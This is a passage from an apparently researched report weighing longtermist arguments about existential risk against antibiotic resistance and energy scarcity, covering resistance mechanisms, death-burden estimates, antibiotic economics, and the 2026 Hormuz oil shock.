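Perhaps the best answer to Thorstad is to appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a 0.01% risk should still value the 10% cut at 16 centuries or more. A longtermist therefore only has to give the time of perils a modest chance. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more varied patterns of risk so that users can test how much such assumptions matter. But the appeal to uncertainty relies on the most favourable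 scenario dominating the average, and many people distrust that way of deciding.

### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory that requires such gambles "fanatical", and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most likely ways their argument could fail.

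Avoiding fanaticism also has a consequence that seems unreasonable. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that begins with a large, certain benefit. Each later gamble offers a slightly smaller chance of a vastly better prize, until the last offers almost no chance of an enormous one. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must refuse to move to the next gamble at some step. At that step, no improvement in the prize, however great, would make up for a tiny drop in the odds.

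The objection has less force for governments than for individuals. People wear helmets to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, without being considered fanatical. A government that spends $1bn to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000 acts on better odds. A donor who contributes $10,000 to the same work lowers the risk by one in ten billion, which is too small for the comparison with wearing a helmet to hold. She could reply that she is helping to fund a project whose combined effect is not tiny, as a voter might say about an election.

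A related worry is that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. A medieval longtermist might have decided that spreading Christianity by force was best for the future. Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on AI safety has a definite purpose and is more likely to achieve it than to backfire. However, each project needs its own evidence for this. Ord, who wants much more spending on existential risk, thinks it would be a mistake to develop ways of deflecting asteroids, because people could use them to steer one towards the Earth.

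### People who might never exist

Many people think extinction would be terrible because of everyone it would kill, but that failing to create more people harms nobody. Philosophers call this view *person-affecting*. In its strict form, an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone. Parfit tested this by imagining a world where everybody chooses a very long life and no new people come after them. Human history would end with them, but the strict view implies that nothing bad would have happened, because nobody would be worse off.

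If that is right, Parfit's two wars differ by only 80 million deaths, and the risk of an AI killing everyone should be compared with resistant infections mainly by the harm to people who already exist or will exist anyway. But the strict view is hard to apply to climate change. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. A person born into a hotter world would otherwise never have lived, so she cannot say that the policy made her worse off. Most people still think the hotter world is worse. Parfit argued more generally that if extra people are going to exist, it is better that they be the ones with better lives, even though the people who never exist as a result lose nothing.

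Some person-affecting theories compare how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they happen to be. Under these theories, little is lost if future generations never exist, but a great deal is lost if billions of people live badly under a permanent AI dictatorship. Greaves and MacAskill point out that doubts about the value of creating people therefore weaken the case for preventing extinction more than the case for preventing permanent bad rule.

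The opposite view also has a difficulty. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, worries that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, survival seems preferable even when it makes life much worse for many present and future people. A longtermist who adds up welfare can avoid this conclusion by accepting that a sufficiently miserable future would be worse than extinction, but must then defend the premise that the future will be good.

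### Discounting

Economists often give less weight to later benefits. There are good reasons to do this with money, because people may be richer in future and a planned benefit may never arrive. *Pure time preference* is different, because it gives a person's welfare less weight simply for coming later. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. At that rate, if 100 million people were born every year for ever, they would together count for only as much as 10 billion people born today.

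Greaves and MacAskill accept that discounting future wellbeing at even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They reject such discounting, as almost all moral philosophers do, because when someone suffers seems to be no reason to care less about their suffering. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38% favoured a zero rate. A person can also think that we owe more to people alive now, as parents owe more to their own children, without thinking that later lives matter less in themselves.

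Extinction risk has a similar effect without any ethical assumption. A constant 20% risk per century reduces the expected value of later benefits by about 0.22% a year, because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. Thorstad can therefore treat all generations equally and still arrive at a modest value for the future.

### What present people would pay

Even someone who accepts longtermist values may doubt that they determine what to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, people ought to choose one of the best options. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the idea that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. For a government, those considerations include its duties to the citizens who elect it and pay for its decisions.

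In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) think democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument. If the future is worth trillions of lives, that argument implies a government should impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for a minute reduction in existential risk. But they argue that governments do not need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

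The method starts from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. An official can add up what the whole population would pay to lower the risk of nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster, and compare the total with the cost, without putting a value on people who may never exist.

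This approach avoids most of the disputes about distant centuries, but it does not automatically favour AI. A drug that cures resistant infections also saves people alive today, and officials would judge it by the same test. Probability and cost therefore matter much more than in the longtermist calculation, where a population of 10²⁴ can outweigh almost any doubt about either. Under cost-benefit analysis, governments would also stop once further safety costs more than their citizens would pay for it, a limit that longtermists regard as far too low.

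### Survival or a better future

MacAskill has since questioned whether longtermists should concentrate on survival. In 2025 essays on "better futures", he and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argue that improving the future may matter more than ensuring humanity's survival. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, expresses the value of the future as roughly *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century and *F* is how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

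Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the future is worth 0.08. Raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising *F* by one point adds 0.008, eight times as much. If people can instead close 1% of the gap between each figure and 100%, the ratio is 36, because *F* has much further to rise. MacAskill thinks the problem of a mediocre future is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected. Few people want distant star systems put to good use as much as they want to stay alive. He calculates that Americans would value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all at over $1 trillion.

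The conclusion depends heavily on *F*. Someone who thinks a free and comfortable society is nearly as good as a future can get might set *F* at 90%, which would make an extra point of survival worth slightly more than an extra point of quality. The low figure makes sense only if the best achievable future is vastly better than a decent one, and that is a contested ethical judgement as much as a forecast.

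Someone who accepts the low figure would still do much of their work on AI, but with different aims. MacAskill's examples include preventing military coups that rely on AI and deciding what rights AI systems should have. If his case fails, he expects the reason will be that these problems are too hard to make progress on. Rules for space or for the rights of AI systems may require many governments to agree, whereas one country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic by itself. New fields also take years to produce results, so he thinks the most neglected of this work is more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

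## Antibiotic resistance

Researchers have estimated the deaths from resistant infections in every country, so a health ministry choosing between an infection programme and a tiny cut in extinction risk has figures for at least one side of the comparison. It is harder to estimate how much worse resistance could get and how much good extra money would do.

### How resistance arises and spreads

Bacteria occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA to divide. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful, but a few protect the cell from a drug. Among the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, roughly one cell in 100 million resists the drug rifampicin by chance, and one in a million resists isoniazid. An infected lung can hold a billion cells, so about ten of them may resist rifampicin before treatment starts. If the patient takes only rifampicin, it kills the others and those ten multiply.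 Doctors therefore prescribe the drugs together. Only about one cell in 100 trillion resists both, so a lung with a billion cells almost certainly contains none.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance genes from other bacteria. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that one cell can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. A single plasmid may hold genes for resistance to several drugs. Some of these genes produce enzymes that break down penicillin and related drugs. Others alter the part of the cell that a drug attacks, or produce pumps that push the drug out.

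Resistant bacteria would mostly stay rare if people did not use antibiotics. A course of antibiotics for a sore throat also kills some of the trillions of bacteria in the gut, which makes room for any resistant strain there. The patient may then carry that strain for months. Antibiotics have the same effect in livestock, especially when farmers add low doses to feed to prevent disease or speed up growth. Resistance often slows a cell's growth a little, so resistant strains can become less common once people stop using a drug. They seldom disappear, because later mutations can restore some of the lost growth, and because a plasmid with resistance genes for five drugs still helps bacteria survive while people use any of the five.

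Resistant strains spread in hospitals on hands, catheters and ventilators, among people who are already ill and taking antibiotics. Untreated sewage carries them into rivers and wells, and travellers bring them home in their guts. In 2008, doctors in Sweden found a gene called NDM-1 in bacteria from a man who had been in hospital in New Delhi. The gene makes bacteria resistant to carbapenems, which doctors often save for infections that resist other drugs. Within a few years, laboratories had found it on several continents.

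Resistance usually harms patients by delaying effective treatment. Someone with sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs, needs the right drug within hours, but a laboratory may take days to identify it. The doctor has to guess, and if the strain resists the first drug, the patient gets sicker while waiting for the results. The next drug may be more toxic, which older people tolerate badly. In many places the results never come. According to The Straits Times, only 36% of countries have a national reference laboratory that can test all the bacteria and fungi the WHO monitors.

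Antibiotic resistance makes surgery and chemotherapy riskier. Surgeons give antibiotics before they operate to keep wounds and new joints from becoming infected. Chemotherapy destroys white blood cells, so cancer patients may need antibiotics to survive even when the treatment is working against the cancer.

### Counting the deaths

The most widely quoted figures come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates what kills and disables people in every country. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, The Lancet, 2024) covers 22 kinds of bacteria in 204 countries and territories. It draws on 520 million records, including death certificates, hospital discharges, laboratory tests and drug sales.

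Death certificates rarely list resistance, so the team had to estimate how many deaths it caused. They first estimated how many deaths involved sepsis, what share of those came from each type of infection, and what share of each type came from each bacterium. Then they estimated how often each bacterium was resistant and how much resistance raised the patient's risk of dying.

The study reports two death totals because it compares resistant infections both with no infection and with infections that ordinary drugs can treat. Suppose 300 people with resistant bloodstream infections die, and 200 of them would have died even if ordinary drugs had worked. All 300 deaths are *associated* with resistance, and 100 are *attributable* to it. A vaccine that prevented the infections could have saved all 300 people, while a new drug could have saved only 100.

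| | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) | 2025–2050 (forecast total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable deaths | 1.14m | 1.91m | 39.1m |
| Associated deaths | 4.71m | 8.22m | 169m |

The associated deaths include the attributable ones, but news reports sometimes add the two together. ABC Color's *Resistencia de bacterias a antimicrobianos podría causar 39 millones de muertes* (2026), for example, describes the 4.7 million associated deaths as additional to the million direct deaths. The ratio of the 2021 totals implies that a resistant infection was, on average, about a third more likely to kill than the same infection would have been if treatable.

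Between 1990 and 2021, deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance fell from 488,000 to 193,000 among children under five but rose by about 90%, to 519,000, among people aged 70 and over. The decline among children coincided with wider vaccination and better sanitation. IHME's press release *More than 39 million deaths from antibiotic-resistant infections estimated* (2024) forecasts 103,000 deaths among young children and 1.26 million among people over 70 in 2050.

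This shift matters when comparing resistance with other problems. In the forecast, attributable deaths rise by 70% between 2022 and 2050, but DALYs rise by only 9%, because people who die at older ages lose fewer years of life. The age-adjusted death rate falls from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000, so most of the extra deaths come from a larger and older population. Between 1990 and 2019, population growth and ageing similarly added about 2.5 million associated deaths a year, compared with 0.9 million from changes in the bacteria, but better prevention and treatment of sepsis reduced the total by 3.1 million.

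The study also models two better futures. In one, every country that lags behind treats serious infections by 2030 as well as a country near the top of the range did in 2021, which prevents 92 million deaths by 2050. In the other, new drugs gradually halve the burden from Gram-negative bacteria by 2036, which prevents 11.1 million deaths. These bacteria, which include *E. coli*, have an extra outer membrane that keeps many drugs out. The two results are not directly comparable because the 92 million includes people whose infections are not resistant, which is how it can exceed the 39 million deaths attributed to resistance. The halving is also an assumption about what new drugs would achieve. Still, Naghavi and colleagues are probably right that better health care could do far more than new drugs alone, since bacteria will become resistant to those drugs too.

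All these figures rely heavily on modelling. The data on how sepsis deaths divide among types of infection came from only 23 countries, and few countries monitored resistance before 2000. The team also assumed that resistance raises the risk of death equally everywhere and at every age. Even so, the study is a large improvement on the best-known earlier forecast. That forecast, from a British review that began in 2014, was 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Campaigners still quote the figure, which also covers HIV and malaria.

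### Newer figures

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) measures how common resistance is among more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. One in six of those recorded in 2023 was resistant. According to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), resistance to over 40% of the antibiotics monitored rose between 2018 and 2023, typically by 5–15% a year. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that 45% of *E. coli* and 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, another gut bacterium, now resist third-generation cephalosporins, a standard treatment for serious infections.

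These rates may overstate resistance among patients in general, because doctors in poorer countries often send samples only after a first treatment has failed. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48% of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures. A rise of 10% a year would be alarming if it continued, but five years of patchy data are not enough to tell whether it will.

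In October 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that resistant germs and related threats cause 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year in the United States. According to Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million*, the agency says these totals cannot be compared with the 2.8 million infections and 35,000 deaths in its 2019 report. The new totals include strep throat, for example, and 11,339 deaths from *C. diff*, a gut infection that antibiotic use encourages but that is not usually resistant itself. PhillyVoice's *Superbugs are becoming a bigger public health threat, CDC warns* (2026) calls the difference a steep increase, but most of the apparent rise in deaths comes from a change in what the agency counted, since the 2019 toll exceeds 48,000 once *C. diff* is added.

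### How bad it could get

Death rates from before antibiotics offer one way to set an upper limit on the harm from resistance, since the worst case is that every antibiotic stops working. According to US death records, infectious diseases killed about 800 of every 100,000 people in 1900 and about 280 in 1937, just before the first effective drugs came into wide use. Much of that decline came from cleaner water, better food and better housing, which resistance would not take away.

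If the whole world returned to the 1937 rate, infections would kill about 22 million people a year. That is more each year than the WHO's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021 combined. The population would still grow, because about 130 million babies are born each year and a little over 60 million people die. Even at the 1900 rate, infections would kill about 64 million people a year, which would roughly halt population growth but not reverse it.

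The estimate of 22 million could be too low, because the world has a larger share of old people than the United States had in 1937, and many patients now need antibiotics to survive other medical treatment. It could also be too high, because it includes diseases that vaccines now prevent. These corrections don't seem large enough to make resistance an extinction threat. At 22 million deaths a year, resistance would take 36 years to kill a tenth of today's population, and people would be looking for alternatives to antibiotics during that time.

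A total loss of antibiotics is also a long way off. Deaths attributable to resistance rose by only about 8% between 1990 and 2021, while the world's population grew by nearly half. Resistance develops separately in each species and for each drug, and in some cases it has never developed. The bacterium that causes strep throat, for example, remains susceptible to penicillin after about 80 years of use. In WBHM's *Study: We're losing the fight against drug-resistant infections*, Kevin Ikuta, an author of the burden study, describes treatment as a battle "we're trying to lose as slowly as possible", and so far the loss has been slow. However, resistant infections are only about a third deadlier than susceptible ones while doctors still have other drugs to try, and the gap would widen if the last of those drugs failed.

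Most of the bacteria responsible are also unlikely to cause a sudden worldwide disaster. *Klebsiella* lives harmlessly in many healthy people and mainly kills people weakened by age, surgery or illness. Plague is more worrying, because the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans and one form of plague spreads through the air. But isolation can stop even airborne plague, which killed about 60,000 people in Manchuria in the winter of 1910–11, including nearly everyone who caught it. The physician Wu Lien-teh had no effective drug, but quarantine, travel bans and gauze masks ended the outbreak within months.

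Civilisation could also survive but lose its long-term potential. A world without antibiotics would be poorer and have to give up some surgery. But people built railways, universities and democratic states before they had these drugs, so it is hard to see why losing antibiotics would permanently prevent progress. Naturally occurring resistance is therefore very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

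### Resistance during a pandemic

Resistance could still act as a risk factor by making a pandemic worse. In 1918, most influenza victims probably died of bacterial pneumonia that set in after the virus had damaged their lungs. Doctors today could treat many such patients with antibiotics, but resistance is making these drugs less effective.

Suppose a new influenza virus would kill 0.5% of humanity if antibiotics worked and 1% if they all failed. Their failure would then cause 40 million additional deaths, about as many as the burden study attributes to resistance through 2050. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of occurring each year, the failure of antibiotics would add an expected 400,000 deaths a year, roughly a third of today's attributable deaths. The burden study does not include these deaths, but the real addition is probably much smaller, because this estimate assumes that all antibiotics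 fail.

This effect matters much less for extinction. A virus able to kill nearly everyone would have to be extremely lethal by itself, so antibiotics would save few people. An attacker might also make plague or anthrax bacteria resistant, perhaps with help from AI, but preventing that mostly means controlling biological weapons.

Better evidence supports the opposite effect, that a pandemic makes resistance worse. *CDC Releases New AR Threats Report*, from APIC, a US association of infection-control staff, reports that seven types of resistant infection acquired in US hospitals rose by a combined 20% between 2019 and 2022. Worldwide, however, deaths from resistance fell in 2020 and 2021, probably because masks, handwashing and distancing also reduced the spread of bacteria.

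### Why new antibiotics lose money

Doctors hold a good new antibiotic in reserve for patients whom older drugs cannot cure, because every use gives bacteria a chance to adapt. This is sensible medicine, but it means the company sells far less of the drug than it would of a good new cancer drug, which doctors prescribe to everyone it might help.

A company might spend $1bn developing a drug, including the cost of failed attempts, and then find that only 20,000 patients a year need it. At $2,000 per course, sales would be $40m a year, or $400m over the ten years before cheaper copies appear. A higher price would help only partly, because US hospitals often receive one fixed payment for a patient's whole stay and must cover an expensive antibiotic from their own budgets. Millions of people who never take the drug also benefit from knowing it exists, but they pay nothing for that benefit.

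Achaogen, a Californian company, won US approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Large companies have been withdrawing from the field. *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (Sabiiti, 2026) reports that the major companies tracked by the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, had 92 antimicrobial projects in 2021 and only 60 in 2026. Eight small and medium-sized firms now run almost a quarter of the projects the foundation follows, according to *AMR Benchmark Finds Progress Against Superbugs but Urges Faster Action* (Ezeobi, 2026). One success is GSK's gepotidacin, which *AMR Benchmark 2026* (Express Pharma, 2026) describes as the first new class of oral antibiotic for simple urinary infections in nearly 30 years.

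Governments and charities can use *push* funding to subsidise research before anyone knows whether it will work. CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, supports early projects this way, and in 2020 drug companies committed about $1bn to the AMR Action Fund for later trials. Push funding gets more drugs through development but does not make them profitable, and neither would faster discovery, including with AI. Achaogen went bankrupt even though US government money had helped to pay for its antibiotic plazomicin.

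*Pull* funding rewards a company for producing a useful drug. Under a subscription, a health service pays a fixed annual fee for access regardless of how much of the drug it uses, so the company has no reason to encourage overuse. In 2022, England's National Health Service began paying up to £10m a year for each of two antibiotics, and Britain has since opened the scheme to others. Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world's spending on medicines, so if every country paid in proportion, a £10m British fee would mean about £330m a year worldwide, enough to recover the drug's $1bn cost within a few years.

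Most countries do not help fund new antibiotics, because they benefit from them whoever pays. The United States matters most because it is the largest market, and Congress has discussed paying for antibiotics by subscription for years. An earlier proposal, the PASTEUR Act, would have paid between $750m and $3bn per drug. A bill introduced in February 2026 would also change how the federal government pays for antimicrobials.

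There is a reasonable case for caution about such large sums. Naghavi and colleagues point out that most drugs in late development are variants of existing classes, and that bacteria often show resistance before a drug reaches the market. A government could easily overpay for a drug that adds little. Subscriptions in rich countries also do not by themselves help patients elsewhere. Sabiiti reports that only 14% of the projects target children under five, although young children account for more than half of attributable deaths in western sub-Saharan Africa.

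### Targets and spending

In September 2024, governments agreed at the United Nations to reduce deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. They also aimed to raise $100m in new money to help at least 60% of countries fund their national plans by then. The burden study forecasts that deaths attributable to resistance will instead rise, from 1.20 million in 2019 to 1.28 million in 2030.

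In a 2026 WHO survey of 183 countries, nearly 90% had a national plan against antimicrobial resistance, but only 42 countries (23%) said they had financed, carried out and monitored theirs. Governments adopted a new global plan for 2026 to 2036 in May (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). A draft of that plan also mentions a new independent panel to review the evidence (*Draft updated global action*, 2026). These steps may come too late for the 2030 target, because a study of 193 countries found that national plans took about five years to produce measurable improvements (summarised in AMR Insights, *Evaluation of antimicrobial resistance governance across 193 countries*, 2026).

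Meanwhile, some funding has fallen. In 2025 the British government announced the end of the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries and helped to finance the burden study. In the United States, CDC (2026) notes that its funding for resistance has returned to pre-pandemic levels, somewhat under $200m a year, because emergency pandemic money was withdrawn. By comparison, HealthDay's *CDC Names The 4 Most Dangerous Superbugs In The U.S* (2026) reports that germs caught in US hospitals and other medical settings add nearly $12bn a year to healthcare costs.

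Nobody has a complete figure for world spending on antibiotic resistance. Public and charitable funding for research on it is probably between $1bn and $2bn a year. Clean water, vaccination and hospital hygiene also prevent resistant infections and cost vastly more, but few budgets list them under resistance. The problem therefore looks moderately neglected if only research is counted, but much less so if these measures are included.

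*World Health Assembly, 18–23 May 2026* (2026), a forum post quoting the news site Health Policy Watch, gives the WHO's estimate that better prevention, vaccination and prescribing could avert 110 million deaths associated with resistance and bring nearly $1 trillion in economic gains by 2050. The Center for Global Development, a US think tank, estimated in 2024 that spending on new antibiotics and better treatment would return about $28 for every dollar. Both organisations want governments to spend more, and both estimates depend on health systems delivering the improvements.

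A rough, more cautious estimate for new drugs assumes that preventing the 11.1 million deaths in the Gram-negative scenario would take 15 drugs, each needing $4bn in pull payments. The total would be $60bn, or about $5,400 per death prevented, which is close to the roughly $4,000 per life saved by malaria nets. But if the drugs worked half as well as the scenario assumes, the cost per death prevented would double. Well over half of the people saved would also be over 70, whereas nets mainly save young children. Better care in sub-Saharan Africa would benefit the young much more. In the burden study's scenario, it would save about 7 million children under five there by 2050, and roughly as many people over 70.

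## Energy scarcity

It helps to consider energy poverty, supply shocks and long-run depletion separately, because a measure that eases one may not ease another. An emergency oil reserve, for example, can soften a supply shock but won't bring a power line to a village. Over 560 million people in sub-Saharan Africa live without electricity, according to allAfrica (2026). Better hospital care in the region depends partly on electricity, because clinics need it to refrigerate vaccines and run laboratories.

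### Energy poverty

*Tracking SDG7*, from ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme, reports that 655 million people lack electricity and about two billion cook with polluting fuels such as wood, charcoal and kerosene. The International Energy Agency's estimates of people without electricity are higher. Its *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025) gives 730 million for 2024, only 11 million fewer than the year before. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* gives about 720 million, according to PressAfrik's *Électricité, cuisson propre et panneaux solaires* (2026). That is about 65 million more than ESMAP's figure, or about six years of progress at the 2024 rate.

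Progress has since sped up. A record number of Africans gained electricity in 2025, largely through solar panels and other off-grid equipment (Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues, 2026, *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025*). Access to clean cooking is growing more slowly than the population. About 12 million people in sub-Saharan Africa gained it in 2024, but the number without it still rose by 14 million.

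Smoke from cooking and heating kills about 3 million people a year, according to ESMAP. That is about 2.6 times the deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance in 2021. Fine particles from the smoke enter the lungs and raise the risk of pneumonia, stroke, and heart and lung disease. Researchers estimate the deaths with models that link exposure to disease. HAPIN, the best trial of a remedy, gave gas stoves and free fuel to half of 3,200 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda. Their exposure to fine particles fell by about two thirds, but their babies were not significantly heavier at birth or less likely to catch severe pneumonia. The trial was too short to show whether cleaner air prevents heart and lung disease in adults, which accounts for most of the estimated deaths.

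Electricity may also bring smaller benefits at first than its supporters hope. The economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered cheap grid connections to randomly chosen households in rural Kenya and found little effect on income, health or schooling over the next few years. Many families could not afford appliances. A clinic or workshop would probably gain more from a connection than a house with one lamp.

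The IEA estimates that giving everyone electricity by 2035 would cost about $24bn a year, and giving everyone clean cooking by 2040 another $4bn a year. The IEA's earlier *Financing Electricity Access in Africa* put the cost of electricity for that continent at $15bn a year. Nine years at $24bn comes to $216bn, or $300 for each person now without power. That is good value if electricity changes the course of a person's life, but not if the Kenyan results are typical.

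### Supply shocks

The largest energy supply shock on record began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, roughly a fifth of what the world uses. Crude exports from the Gulf fell by 82% between January and June, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil markets brace for prolonged squeeze as Hormuz blockage deepens* (2026). Iraq, which has few other routes to the sea, exported 3.8 million barrels a day in January and none in June. An attack on 2 March shut Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, the largest producer of liquefied natural gas. Producers elsewhere made up about three quarters of the lost gas, according to the IEA.

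Energy Digital's *IEA* puts the loss of oil at about 11 million barrels a day, more than double the 1973 and 1979 shocks combined. By November the cumulative loss had reached 2.8 billion barrels, about four weeks of normal world consumption, according to News' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Brent crude, the international benchmark, was just below $110 a barrel in October, up about 80% since the start of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Oil wavers near five-month high as Iran threats vie with flows* (2026). By 2 December it had fallen to about $95. Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) reported that day that Gulf exports had recovered to over 80% of their pre-war level but that tankers were again hitting mines. Some analysts now expect an oil surplus in 2027, according to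 The Business Times' *Oil jumps as Mideast attacks loom over warnings of 2027 surplus*.

Few people can quickly replace a car or a boiler, so when oil runs short, its price has to rise a lot before they use much less. Stored oil can limit the rise for a while. In July, JP Morgan estimated that world supply had fallen by 11.1 million barrels a day and demand by 5.1 million, which left a gap of 6 million for stocks to fill. Boston 25 News' *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'* reports that the IEA had coordinated the release of 400 million barrels from emergency stocks in March, enough to fill a gap of that size for about 67 days.

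When supplies run short, rich buyers outbid poor ones. American drivers used 3% less petrol between May and September than a year earlier, while fuel costs and shortages reduced electricity use in Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). The price of cooking gas doubled in some African markets, which may push families back to wood and charcoal. Food also becomes more expensive, because farmers need diesel and manufacturers make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas. Farmers who cannot afford fertiliser in spring harvest less in autumn, so hunger can follow a fuel shock by many months.

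There is no good count of deaths from the 2026 shock. *The Economist* used a model to estimate that expensive energy caused about 68,000 extra deaths in Europe in the winter of 2022–23, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, mostly because people could not keep warm. The 2026 shock could kill many more people in poorer countries. However, a global catastrophe means about 800 million deaths, and nothing about the 2026 shock, the largest energy shock on record, suggests harm on that scale. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said the world economy had proved resilient, but he expects the damage to deepen the longer the disruption lasts.

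Governments are also reducing their exposure to disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. More than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30% of their oil through the strait. If shipping there stays dangerous for years, the IEA thinks new pipelines, other producers and lower demand could cut the volume that has to pass through it to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035.

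### Depletion and the peak-oil forecasts

Supplies could also shrink because people have used up the fuel that is easiest to extract. Analysts measure how hard a source is to exploit by its *energy return on investment* (EROI), the energy it yields divided by the energy used to obtain it. If an oil company burns the equivalent of 5 barrels to produce 100, the EROI is 20 and 95 barrels are left for other uses. In general, the share left over is 1 − 1/EROI.

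| EROI | Energy spent to obtain 100 units | Energy left for other uses | Output needed to leave 90 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 113 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 180 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 20 | 450 |

A fall from 20 to 10 in the ratio of energy produced to energy used to produce it hardly matters, but below about 5 the energy left over drops quickly. Some writers therefore fear that as companies turn to deep water and tar sands, the energy industry will consume so much of its own output that the rest of the economy shrinks.

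EROI gives only a rough warning of energy scarcity. Estimates for the same source vary widely, depending on whether the analyst counts only extraction or also includes refineries, roads and power lines. The measure also treats all energy as equally useful. A petrol car turns only about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion, while an electric car converts most of its charge, so drivers who switch need much less energy to travel the same distance.

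Forecasts that oil would soon run short have a poor record. In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert reasoned that output from a finite resource rises, peaks when about half of it is gone, and then falls. He predicted that US production would peak between 1965 and about 1970. It did peak in 1970, but passed that level in 2018. He also expected world output to peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced more than twice that much in 2000 and still more afterwards. In 1998 the oil geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that world production of conventional oil would begin to decline before 2010. Conventional output did roughly level off, but other sources kept the total rising. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* reports that the world used record amounts of oil, gas and coal in 2024.

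The main mistake was to treat the amount of recoverable oil as fixed. *Reserves* include only the oil that companies have found and can extract profitably with current methods, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve. In 1980 the world had reserves of about 680 billion barrels, enough for 30 years at that year's rate of consumption. By 2020 people had used far more than that, yet reserves stood at about 1,700 billion barrels. High prices had paid for exploration, and American companies had learned to drill sideways through shale and crack the rock with water to release the oil.

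Oil is finite, and better drilling cannot postpone a decline for ever, but consumption may fall first. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that the IEA expects demand for oil and coal to peak around 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies. Oil can also become scarce while plenty remains underground. In November 2025, Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) reported that the IEA expected ample oil at a steady $60–65 a barrel, but war overturned that forecast within four months.

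### Minerals, grids and the pace of change

The better reason to worry about long-run scarcity is the supply of minerals such as copper, lithium and rare earths, which are needed for the solar panels, batteries and power lines that are supposed to replace fossil fuels. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that the IEA considers strategic, with an average share of 70%, and governments restrict trade in more than half of the 20. A blockade or export ban could therefore halt much of the world's construction of this equipment.

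Such a ban would do less immediate harm than an oil embargo. A car stops within days if its owner can't buy petrol, but solar panels keep producing power for decades after the supply of new ones ends. Importers would have months or years to open other refineries or redesign their products. In the meantime they would pay more and build less, which matters most in countries with little equipment so far.

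Slow grid construction is a more immediate constraint. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026) reports that a renewable project usually takes one to five years, while transmission lines can take three to five times as long. A finished solar farm may therefore wait years for a connection. Generating capacity can also be a poor guide to supply. In Africa, the IEA expects solar panels to make up almost 40% of generating capacity by 2035 but to provide less than 20% of electricity, according to Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026). Panels produce nothing at night, so the rest has to come from storage or other power stations.

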